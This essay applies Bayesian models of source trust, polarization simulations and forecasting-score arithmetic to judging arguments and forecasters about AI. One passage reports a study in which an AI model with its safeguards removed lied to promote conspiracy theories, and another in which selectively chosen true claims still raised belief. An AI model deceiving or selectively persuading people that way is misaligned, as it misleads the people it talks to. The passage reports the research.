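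The listener's rates of 80% and 40% are invented, but there is some evidence about how well real people judge technical work on AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. For each research question, four researchers gave scores alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. After it, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about. Agreement reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, chosen partly because their scores clearly differed. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

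Agreement between researchers can be turned into a rough estimate of their accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers err independently, two people who are each right with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 68% implies 80%. The invented listener, given one sound and one unsound argument and guessing when they seem equally good, would pick the sound one 70% of the time. That puts an amateur in the same range as the specialists, which probably overrates the amateur. The specialists may have been capable of more, since a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they had only about ten minutes per proposal.

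### What the speaker leaves out

A listener can also follow every step of an argument and still have heard only part of the case. One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. In the essay, David and Ernie both say they are giving their best possible explanation, but real speakers seldom give theirs.

Employees of AI companies may have used models that nobody outside has seen. Suppose two people give the same public argument that AI will soon be able to run a laboratory experiment unaided. The listener fully understands the argument and, based on it, thinks the claim is 40% likely. One speaker has read the same papers as everyone else, so that speaker's confidence adds nothing. The other has spent a month testing an unreleased model. If testers in that position are confident in 80% of the cases where such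 a claim is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false, this tester's confidence should move the listener from 40% to 73%. The tester's confidence still matters after the listener has understood the argument because it also reflects what the tester saw in the model. The listener can't inspect that evidence, and can only ask how often this person's claims about unreleased models have held up.

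A speaker can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing which ones to make. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a newspaper article that reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers and strongly implied that most were opposed. In the survey behind it, 19% were opposed and the rest were unsure or hadn't answered. A reader who looked up the 36% would have found it correct.

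Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In one experiment the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-check rated just 6% of its claims for the conspiracies as clearly false, yet average belief in them still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The few false claims may have contributed to the rise, but a selection of mostly accurate claims was enough to increase belief in theories that were usually false.

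Checking what a speaker presents doesn't reveal what they omitted. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence they did consider can't remove that advantage. Someone who habitually considers only half the evidence will tend to forecast badly, so a long run of accurate forecasts is some assurance that the speaker has considered the rest.

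### A weak step in a long argument

Doubts about the individual steps of an argument add up faster than people expect. *The Role Of Arguer Credibility In Argument Evaluation* (1998) considers the shortest possible argument, with one premise and one inference. A listener who is 80% sure of each should be 64% sure that the argument succeeds. A listener who is 95% sure of each step in a ten-step argument should be about 60% sure of the whole.

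The AI Futures Project published a simulation to support the dates in its *AI 2027* scenario. In June 2025, titotal (2025) examined it in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal is a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it. The code was only about 300 lines long. Much of the critique concerned the simulation's superexponential curve for the length of tasks that AI can complete, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. titotal thought the curve's shape had no good justification. The project's forecasters released an improved model that month, but by titotal's account most of the objections still applied.

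In this case, the argument largely removed the need to rely on authority. The code was public and titotal explained the faults with graphs, so a reader who could follow the explanation had little reason to ask who the AI expert was.

But few readers could have found the faults themselves. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had already explored the simulation's code and thought the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero. By their own account, they still missed how strange the curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found. Someone who had read only the scenario would have had almost no chance of noticing these problems.

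Laying everything out didn't end the disagreement either. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's work but objects that it demands too close a match between the model and past data, and that it overreaches in several places. How closely a forecasting model should fit past data is a matter of judgment, and people with experience of such models are likely to judge it better.

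Refuting an argument, like discrediting a speaker, only removes the support it gave the claim. The faults in the simulation were a good reason to stop relying on it, but they weren't evidence that AI would develop slowly.

### Could authority screen off the argument instead?

Another early reader complained that Yudkowsky had assumed his conclusion. This reader said that rearranging a few words would give an equally plausible case that authority screens off argument, and that many medieval scholars treated a claim as well supported only if the right authorities approved of it.

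One way to answer this is to imagine interfering with either the experts or the evidence. If a mining company bribed every geologist to change their minds about a rock's age, the evidence in the rock would stay the same, whereas if somebody discovered new evidence in the rock, honest geologists would change their minds. So evidence influences expert belief but not the reverse, which supports Yudkowsky's picture of how truth, arguments and experts are connected.

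This doesn't settle what a listener should do, though, because a listener has only an impression of the argument's quality. The forecaster's verdict is also an impression of it, and which one makes the other unnecessary depends on how accurate they are.

We can test the reader's suggestion with the earlier figures. Learning that the forecaster endorses the argument gives the listener 75% confidence. Hearing the argument afterwards should raise that to 86% if it seems sound to the listener, or lower it to 50% if it seems unsound. So the argument still counts after the listener knows about the endorsement. It would stop counting if the forecaster never made mistakes, or if the listener couldn't tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

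The critical reader was therefore wrong about arguments in general but nearly right about some listeners. If someone who knows no mathematics hears a proof, their own impression of it is almost worthless once they know a competent mathematician's verdict. The same is probably true of most people who hear a technical argument about how training shapes an AI system's goals.

### Refusing to listen

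Some people conclude that they should ignore arguments in fields they don't know, which Alexander calls "epistemic learned helplessness". His 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, later republished on Slate Star Codex, describes how he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in *Ages in Chaos*, and thought the book obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to the rebuttals, which seemed just as good. He then read other unorthodox historians, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. Since he evidently couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, he decided to believe the archaeology professors.

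He notes that this is the correct use of Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing to a listener as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convincing argument should not change the listener's belief, as in the top row of the table. He also thinks that most people are in this position on most subjects, and that refusing to be talked into strange beliefs protects them from swindlers and fanatics.

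The conspiracy experiments give this worry some support. In the first, Costello and colleagues used a model with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). In these conversations, how convincing people found a case was a very poor guide to whether it was true.

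But people did have some resistance to false arguments. The case against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of listeners by 40 points or more, while the case for one moved only 7% that far. After the researchers told the misled participants about the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, average belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. Part of that drop may have come from learning that the AI had deceived them. Even so, someone who has heard only one side of a case is much worse off than someone who has also heard a competent reply.

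Someone who ignores arguments and relies on reputations can still be manipulated. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander describes two magazine articles that disagreed about whether a premenstrual disorder exists only in certain cultures. Each cited about five studies and accused the other side of old-fashioned sexism in medicine. A reader who trusted science but never weighed evidence would have had no way to choose between them. Alexander argues that such a person is easily misled by whoever sounds most certain.

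In debates about AI, too, Nobel laureates, company founders and successful forecasters take opposite sides, so a reader who trusts "the experts" can usually find some who already share the reader's view.

Alexander also spent several years as a teenager believing in Atlantis. Skeptics told him that no serious historian believed in it, but none explained the pyramid-like underwater formations he had seen while diving. He gave up the belief after learning how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial.

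Alexander quotes a partial defense of the skeptics by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson gets emails every day from people with wrong theories about mathematics, quantum mechanics and AI. He can't write a long rebuttal to each, and he thinks some of the senders would be better off trusting experts. Alexander largely agrees. He advises most people to trust experts over their own judgment as a first approximation, and to live with the discomfort when an argument seems overwhelming but the experts reject it.

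He also recommends practising on questions where experts are almost unanimous. A person can study the evidence, reach a verdict and then check whether it matches the experts'. This lets listeners build their own track record as judges of arguments. Without one, they don't know whether their rates are nearer 95% and 10% or 60% and 60%, and people who have never been shown to be wrong tend to assume the better figures.

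### Checking first, then trusting

*The Role Of Arguer Credibility In Argument Evaluation* gives a rule for when to consider the speaker. The listener first judges the premise and the inference using what they already know. If both seem at least 90% likely, they accept the conclusion without needing to consider the speaker. If either seems less likely than that, they consider the speaker's error rate, and accept the doubtful part only if that rate is less than a tenth of the probability they gave it. For example, someone who thinks a premise is 50% likely would need a speaker who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

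The order is sensible, but *The Role Of Arguer Credibility In Argument Evaluation* lets a confident listener stop too soon. As the table shows, a listener who is 90% sure should still care that a good forecaster has rejected the argument. The rule also depends on the listener's own estimates, which are least reliable in the fields where people most need help.

A better rule is that a forecaster's record should count for less the more the listener can check, both for the argument as a whole and for each part of it. Someone who hears a forecast that AI will soon automate research might be able to confirm the arithmetic and look up the published test scores, but have no way to check what the speaker saw inside a company or whether progress on tests carries over to real research. The speaker's record shouldn't affect their view of the arithmetic, but it may be most of the evidence they have on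 the last two points.

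## Can reliability be judged before the outcomes are known?

Many people who warn of long-run risks from AI, or dismiss them, have no track record, because the events they discuss haven't happened and they have never made a scored prediction about anything else. Listeners still decide whom to trust, and *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of doing so.

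Outcome-based trust compares what a source said with what happened. The makers of a pregnancy test try it on many women, wait, and count how often it was right. Belief-based trust compares what a source said with what the listener already thinks. If a guest at a party says that the Earth is flat, the other guests think less of the speaker at once, without investigating the claim.

Outcome-based trust requires an outcome that recurs and that people can observe. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give a trial as a case that lacks this, because jurors hear a witness once, about a single event, and never learn for certain whether the witness was right. People must also agree on what the outcome was. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, note that strictly speaking nobody observes a pregnancy,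 only a belly and later a baby. This hardly matters for pregnancy tests, but people who forecast artificial general intelligence may well disagree about whether it has arrived.

Forecasts of human extinction from AI can't yet be checked against outcomes, so readers tend to find a forecaster less credible when the forecast differs from their own view of the risk.

### Revising belief and trust together

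Erik Olsson's model, which he developed with Staffan Angere, describes this habit in two equations. The listener considers every possible reliability x, from 0 to 1, where x is the probability that what the source says is true. A source with an x of 1 is always right, one with an x of 0.5 might as well toss a coin, and one with an x of 0 is always wrong. The listener gives each x a weight according to how plausible it seems. T is the average reliability under these weights, and P is the probability the listener gives the claim. When the source asserts the claim, the first equation revises the listener's belief:

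new belief = (T × P) / (T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P))

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of T/(1 − T). The second equation revises the weight on each possible reliability:

new weight on x = old weight on x × (x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P)) / (T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P))

When a source makes a statement, either the claim is true and the source is right, or the claim is false and the source is wrong. The part of the equation that contains x adds the probabilities of these two cases for a source of reliability x. The part that contains T does the same using the listener's current estimate of the source's reliability. Reliabilities that make the statement more likely than the current estimate does gain weight, and those that make it less likely lose weight. If the source denies the claim, P and 1 − P swap places.

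Suppose a stranger says that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The listener starts with a T, or estimate of the stranger's reliability, of 67%, a common assumption in this research because people are right more often than not. If the listener gave the claim a 10% chance, belief rises to 18% and T falls to 55%. If the listener gave it a 90% chance, belief rises to 95% and T rises to 74%. If the listener had no view either way, belief rises from 50% to 67% and T doesn't change.

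Listeners in Bovens and Hartmann's model also lose trust in a source that says something unlikely. If r and a are both 0.5, hearing a claim they thought 10% likely lowers r to 0.17. But an unreliable source in that model is only uninformative, so its assertion can never make a claim less likely. In Olsson's model, T can fall below 50%. The source is then anti-reliable, so its assertions are evidence for the opposite. In *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (2014), Vallinder and Olsson accept the consequence that a listener becomes surer of their existing view when a distrusted source says something unexpected.

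The models also differ in what a listener can infer from inconsistency. A reliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model never makes a mistake, so, as Merdes and colleagues point out, a listener who hears a source both assert and deny the same claim knows that it is unreliable. In Olsson's model, such a source might be right 70% of the time, which describes most forecasters better.

### Do people judge speakers this way?

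Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested both halves of the idea in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In their first experiment, 99 people, mostly from email lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing six claims were from 0 to 10, then rated each again after learning who had made it. For one claim, some participants read that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read a less surprising version that recommended plenty of fluids. The speaker, Michael, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

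Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 1.8 points, and unreliable speakers lowered them by about 0.7. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 2.2 points and unreliable speakers lowered them by 1.7.

Olsson's model allows for the fall and Bovens and Hartmann's doesn't. But the fall has another possible explanation. Readers may assume that an unattributed claim came from an ordinary, fairly sensible person. Learning that it came from a drug addict would remove that support, so the rating would drop even if nobody took the addict's word as evidence against the claim. Merdes and colleagues call the evidence for anti-reliability tentative.

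To test whether a claim changes trust in the speaker, Collins and colleagues asked another 131 people to rate the speakers' reliability before and after hearing their claims. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.1. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims had the same effect, but unexpected ones lowered the ratings by only 0.2, which could easily have been chance.

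The last experiment, with 416 people, didn't mention reliability. Participants read that Michael had given someone advice about coughs and later told the same person a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the claim about Fluentem. It seemed 0.64 points less convincing when his cough advice had been surprising than when it had been ordinary. So people carried their opinion of the first claim over to the second without anyone asking them to.

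These speakers lost trust for making claims that listeners doubted but did not know to be false. The unexpected claims had average ratings of 3.0 and 4.3 out of 10 before anyone heard the source. Collins and colleagues say that people in this position track only a "likely track record". Most listeners hear many more doubtful claims about AI than claims they can prove false, so a commentator's reputation with them may be based largely on this kind of record.

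### Does it make beliefs more accurate?

In the 2018 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, an artificial listener heard ten reports about a claim from one source. The researchers controlled whether the claim was true and how reliable the source was. They combined 21 levels of reliability with 21 rates at which claims were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One listener revised its trust in the source using Olsson's equations, starting at 67%. Another assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time.

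The two listeners' final beliefs had very similar Brier scores, though von Sydow and colleagues report that the listener who revised trust did slightly worse when the source was good. Merdes and colleagues added a listener who used Bovens and Hartmann's model one report at a time, and the results were almost identical to those for Olsson's model.

A listener who keeps a fixed level of trust in a source does as well as one who tries to work out how reliable the source is. The listener with fixed trust only needs to be right that the source is right more often than wrong. If it is, and its reports are independent of one another, the listener will eventually reach the truth, and a poor estimate of the source's exact reliability mostly affects how long that takes.

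None of these listeners could recognize a consistent liar, because without other information, ten false reports that agree look the same as ten true ones. A listener inclined to trust the source believes the first report, so the second matches what they expect and they trust the liar more. Starting with no opinion of the source, a T of 50%, doesn't help, because then nothing the source says can change the listener's belief.

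Some listeners did better because they already knew how often claims of this kind were true. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, a listener using Olsson's equations could estimate the source's reliability quite well, and could sometimes tell that it was anti-reliable. But large errors remained. With very reliable sources, these listeners sometimes did worse than those who didn't know the rate, because they were so sure what to expect that they nearly ignored the reports.

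The same thing could happen to a reader who knows that almost every past prediction of catastrophe was false. This knowledge is useful for judging ordinary prophets, but if an excellent forecaster gave a correct warning, the reader would probably conclude that the forecaster wasn't so good after all.

### How listeners split into camps

von Sydow and colleagues then let the listeners talk to one another. They simulated groups of 50, in which each listener received occasional evidence about a claim that was in fact true and could pass on a verdict to neighbors once they were at least 80% sure. Every member of the group had a double who received the same evidence but never talked to anyone.

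When the evidence was right 66% of the time, members of groups that revised their trust reached high confidence in the truth sooner than members of groups with fixed trust. But the groups with fixed trust overtook them within the simulation's 50 steps, because some of the groups that revised their trust had split into two camps with opposite beliefs. Once one camp's trust in the other fell below 50%, it treated everything the other camp said as evidence for its own side, and the split was permanent. When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, the groups that revised their trust still led early, but the later reversal wasn't visible.

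The researchers disagreed about how to interpret this. Reaching the right answer quickly is valuable if the question is whether there is a tiger in the forest, but the drawback is that some groups get stuck.

In 2024 Hahn and colleagues measured how often groups of listeners polarized, meaning that at least one member was more than 99.9% sure a claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure it was false. Isolated listeners with fixed trust never polarized. Either revising trust or communicating was enough to cause polarization. Communication did so because neighbors who repeat each other's evidence count it several times, and it had the larger effect. The two together could produce more polarization than the sum of their separate effects, and larger groups polarized more often.

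These simulated listeners had no feelings, loyalties or financial interests, and all started out undecided. People who argue about AI have all three and rarely start undecided, so the simulations can't show why they disagree. But they do show that two hostile camps can form when everyone is honestly trying to get the answer right, so such camps are poor evidence that either side is arguing in bad faith.

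Distrust can also push people's beliefs apart without anti-reliability. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* studies Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a source is at worst useless. In one example, a juror named Alice thinks the defendant is 75% likely to be guilty and trusts the first source (r = 0.6) more than the second (r = 0.4). Another juror, Bob, thinks guilt is 25% likely and trusts the sources the other way round. If the first source says the defendant is guilty, the second says he isn't, and a is 0.4, Alice's belief in his guilt rises to 87% and Bob's falls to 20%.

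If Alice and Bob had differed only about the defendant's guilt, the same evidence would have moved them in the same direction. They moved apart because they trusted the sources differently. A single report can create such a difference. If both trust a source equally at first and it says that the defendant is guilty, Alice will trust it more and Bob will trust it less. Similarly, one warning might make two people who disagree about AI risk both a little more worried, but leave them with different opinions of the person who gave it. They might then react in opposite ways to the next mixed batch of news.

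### When is disbelief a reason for distrust?

Despite these results, listeners are sometimes right to judge a speaker by what they say. Someone who says that the Earth is flat deserves less trust on other subjects. Olsson's second equation supports this. If the listener knows that a claim is false, P is 0, and the equation becomes the ordinary rule for learning from a known miss, so T falls from 67% to 50%. Outcome-based trust is therefore the special case of belief-based trust in which the listener is certain of the answer.

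With a P of 10%, T falls to 55%. Making a claim that the listener thinks has a 10% chance of being true therefore reduces trust in the speaker almost three-quarters as much as a proven mistake would. Whether that is fair depends on how well founded the 10% is. A listener's confidence that the Earth is round rests on satellite photographs, long-distance flights and much other evidence that the speaker hasn't questioned. The listener's 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe may be little more than a hunch, and it is the estimate the speaker is disputing.

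Judging reliability before the outcomes are known becomes circular when a reader uses a disputed claim to decide whether to trust a forecaster, then uses that judgment to decide whether the claim is true. For example, a reader might distrust a researcher for predicting a catastrophe, then reject the prediction because they distrust the researcher. AI specialists and superforecasters can each accuse the other group of this.

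This can go badly. Suppose the listener who gave the catastrophe a 10% chance hears the stranger give five separate reasons to expect it, and applies Olsson's equations after each one.

| Reasons heard | Belief in the catastrophe | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 21% | 47% |
| 3 | 19% | 41% |
| 4 | 14% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 31% |

The third reason makes the listener less worried. After the fifth, the listener is less worried than before the stranger said anything.

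The listener has counted the same doubt repeatedly. Their low opinion of the claim reduced their trust in the stranger, and the reduced trust then lowered their opinion of the claim. A more careful listener would consider all five statements together. If the claim is true, all five statements are true, which has a probability of 2/7 under the listener's initial weights. If the claim is false, all five are false, which has a probability of 1/21. The likelihood ratio is 6, so belief in the claim should rise from 10% to 40%, assuming the five reasons are independent. T should fall only to 50%.

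Merdes and colleagues argue that updating on one report at a time gives some evidence the wrong weight and makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports. They don't think the exact calculation solves the problem either, because it requires a listener to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning with each new one, and the answer always depends on the listener's initial trust.

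Vallinder and Olsson describe a similar "spiral of distrust" in how people judge their own research. Their simulated inquirers sometimes got a run of misleading results, concluded that their methods were bad, and then misread the accurate results that followed. Inquirers who overrated their own reliability were less likely to fall into the spiral and ended up closer to the truth. Overrating other people's reliability rarely helped.

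Vallinder and Olsson also defend the model against the charge of confirmation bias, arguing that it treats expected and unexpected messages by the same rule. Hahn and colleagues reply in effect that this rule produces a kind of confirmation bias, because it gives more weight to messages that agree with what the listener already believes. The table supports Hahn and colleagues. However, Vallinder and Olsson recommend the model mainly for strangers, such as people talking online, and they note that a few surprising statements needn't change our opinion of someone who has often been right.

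A listener can avoid circular reasoning by judging speakers on claims other than the one in dispute. The participants who doubted Michael about Fluentem because of his advice on coughs were reasoning sensibly, since the two claims are unrelated and they hadn't used their doubts about Fluentem to judge the cough advice. Similarly, a commentator who is wrong about what current AI models can do, or about how companies train them, gives listeners a reason to be more skeptical of that commentator's views on 2050. Listeners can check claims about current models and training without first deciding whether AI will be catastrophic.

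### Ignore a bad forecaster, or believe the opposite?

Even if a source can be anti-reliable, it is nearly always a mistake to treat people who have often been wrong about AI as guides to what won't happen. In *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that bad reasoning doesn't lead people to reliably false conclusions. A fool who says the sun is shining doesn't make it dark outside, and someone who answers true-or-false questions at random will get about half of them right.

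Being wrong most of the time isn't enough to make a forecaster anti-reliable. Suppose that 20 of 200 AI milestones arrive on schedule, and that a forecaster predicted 30 of them, including 9 of the 20 that arrived. 70% of those predictions were wrong. But the forecaster said "yes" to 45% of the milestones that arrived and to only about 12% of those that didn't, so their "yes" has a likelihood ratio of almost 4 and should raise a listener's belief that a milestone will arrive on schedule from 10% to 30%.

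Reversal makes sense only if a forecaster says "yes" less often when the milestone arrives than when it doesn't. If only 2 of the 30 predictions had come true, the forecaster would meet this test, since random guessing would have produced about 3 correct predictions. Even so, the next "yes" should lower a listener's belief only from 10% to 7%, and one fewer correct prediction could easily be bad luck.

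Real anti-reliability usually has a cause. A used-car dealer who knows which car is worse may recommend that one. Merdes and colleagues give the example of an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. In both cases, what the source reports depends on the truth, but in reverse. The assertions of a commentator who is simply confused about AI don't depend on the truth in this way, so listeners with good evidence of the confusion should ignore them. Listeners also need outcomes to tell the confused from the dishonest, and the simulated listeners who trusted consistent liars had no outcomes.

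Many bad forecasts about AI are wrong in a particular direction, and listeners can correct for that. If a forecaster's milestones arrive in roughly the order predicted but usually take three times as long as promised, a listener who multiplies the forecaster's waiting times by three will do much better than one who ignores them. Reversing a forecast is less useful. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer chess champion becomes "not within ten years", which is true but doesn't help anyone choose between 11 years and 100.

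## How long a record is needed to tell skill from luck?

Thirty predictions are too few to tell whether a forecaster who got 2 right, when guessing would get 3 on average, is worse than chance or was unlucky once. Similarly, someone who got six of the last ten questions about AI right may understand the field, but a coin toss would do at least that well 38% of the time.

### What each answer is worth

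The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no questions on which a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose a listener wants to know whether a forecaster is right 60% of the time or is only guessing. A correct answer has a probability of 0.6 if the forecaster is skilled and 0.5 if not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the questions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make any other more or less likely, the ratios multiply:

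likelihood ratio = 1.2^(number right) × 0.8^(number wrong)

Six correct forecasts out of ten give a ratio of 1.2, while 90 out of 150, the same share, give a ratio of about 20.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a forecaster who is right 60% of the time, each question adds an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.0201, to the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches 2.996, which takes about 2.996/0.0201, or 149, questions. For a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, each question adds an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or 0.0823, so about 36 questions are enough.

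| How often the forecaster is right | Ratio for a correct answer | Ratio for a wrong answer | Questions needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 598 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 149 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 8 |

Halving a forecaster's edge over guessing roughly quadruples the record needed to tell skill from luck. These record lengths are only averages. After 150 questions, about one in ten forecasters who really are right 60% of the time would have a record that favors guessing.

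The same numbers come up in gambling. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker who doesn't know this pays even money. A gambler who does know gets the fastest long-run growth by staking a fifth of the bank on heads each time, which multiplies the bank by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives this stake and the growth rate, which is the 0.0201 above. So a record with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have turned $1 into $20 in bets against someone who thought the forecaster was guessing.

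The prior still matters. If one AI commentator in a hundred has this much skill, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the chance that a particular commentator has it from 1% to only 17%.

### Telling two good forecasters apart

Guessing is a low standard. Listeners more often have to choose between two people who both know something, and that takes far longer.

MacKay considers questions whose true chance is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 0.25. A second forecaster always says 60%, and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. Being ten points off raises the average score by only 0.01, while luck moves each score up or down by 0.1. Luck partly cancels out over many questions, but after 100 it still typically moves the average by 0.01, as much as the difference in skill. The second forecaster therefore has a 16% chance of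 beating the perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

MacKay also gives a rule for comparing real people, whose true accuracy is unknown. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, luck should move the gap between their average scores by no more than about d/√N over N questions. If they typically differ by ten percentage points and answer 100 questions, that is 0.01, so the gap should be more than about twice that, 0.02, before anyone concludes that one is better.

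MacKay applies this to a tournament that the mathematics department at the University of York held for the 2010 soccer World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 over 64 matches. The head of department came second, having submitted the bookmakers' odds throughout. MacKay concludes that the win was probably lucky.

### One bet about the Olympiad

Public arguments about AI rarely produce 100 shared questions, and sometimes produce only one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. They looked for claims that would be settled fairly soon and on which their views implied different probabilities. The clearest claim they found was that an AI system built before the contest could win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano,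 2022) gives Christiano's probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%, and later treats Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

AI reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a commenter. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor is 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favor would have been 92/84, or about 1.1. The terms were fair, since Christiano was claiming only that something unlikely wouldn't happen, and being right about that is weak evidence of skill. To build a ratio of 20, Christiano would have needed to win about 33 bets like this one, and Yudkowsky five.

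Even a factor of two is a generous estimate of how much a win should change the relative weight given to the two men's views. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight, then moved the passage to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to change the weights much. Neither had thought about the question for more than a few hours, and Christiano called his own number an intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought the weights should change by a factor closer to 1.05. Another said that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%. If so, the win doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from most people in the field.

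The medal was better evidence about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano wrote beforehand that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds, and he didn't soften that. When someone wins a famous bet about AI, listeners should probably consider what the result implies about AI before judging the winner.

### Ten benchmarks can be one bet

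The calculations above assume independent questions, and questions about AI usually aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster who expects fast progress gives each of ten benchmarks an 80% chance of being beaten by the end of the year, and a forecaster who expects slow progress gives each a 50% chance. All ten are beaten. If the results were independent, the ratio in favor of the first forecaster would be 1.6 to the tenth power, or about 110. But if all ten depended on whether one new training method worked, the forecasters disagreed about a single event, and the ratio is 1.6.

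Most cases lie somewhere between. If every pair of questions has the same correlation c, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always go the same way, then the average of n questions is only as steady as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between them give about as much information as 1.8 independent questions. A record of 150 questions with a correlation of 0.1 gives about as much as nine. However many questions are added, the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation.

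There is some evidence that errors in AI forecasts are correlated. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Last summer, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. When nearly all the errors are in the same direction, forecasters have probably made one mistake about the pace of progress and repeated it on every question, rather than many separate mistakes. By the same reasoning, somebody who was right about ten benchmarks in one year may have made a single correct judgment about the pace of progress.

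A record on AI contains more independent tests if its forecasts are spread over time and across different subjects. Someone who judged the pace of progress correctly in 2021, 2023 and 2025 has been tested on three partly separate periods. Benchmark scores, company revenue, lawsuits and export rules have different causes, so a record that covers all of them also contains more independent tests. But fewer of those tests are relevant to what the next model will be able to do.

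### Winners found afterwards

If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right, since the chance for each person is 1 in 1,024. That person's record will look superb, because ten straight hits are 357 times as likely from someone with a 90% hit rate as from someone guessing.

Ten correct coin calls in a row are about 357 times as likely from someone who is right 90% of the time as from someone guessing. But the listener met the winner because of those ten hits, and has to account for the other 999 people who tried. If one person in 1,000 really can call coins 90% of the time, the prior odds of 1 to 999 become 357 to 999, a probability of about 26%. If nobody can, the winner's chance on the next flip is 50%, like everyone else's. The only good test is to have the winner call another ten flips.

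Thousands of people have published predictions about AI, and journalists look up the ones who turned out to be right. If an interviewer introduces a guest as the person who foresaw some breakthrough, the listener needs to know roughly how many people were making predictions of that kind, and how many other predictions the guest made, to tell skill from luck.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a formal model and find that it fits two laboratory experiments and professionals' forecasts in *Wall Street Journal* surveys.

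In an invented example, ten of 1,000 AI startups will become giants. A careful investor backs 6 startups, including 3 of the future giants. An excitable investor backs 200, including 6 of the future giants. The excitable investor is therefore twice as likely as the careful one to have backed a giant chosen at random from the ten. If a listener knows only that an investor backed a particular giant, and the two types of investor are equally common, the odds are 2 to 1 that the investor is the excitable type. Yet half of the careful investor's picks succeed, compared with 3% of the excitable investor's.

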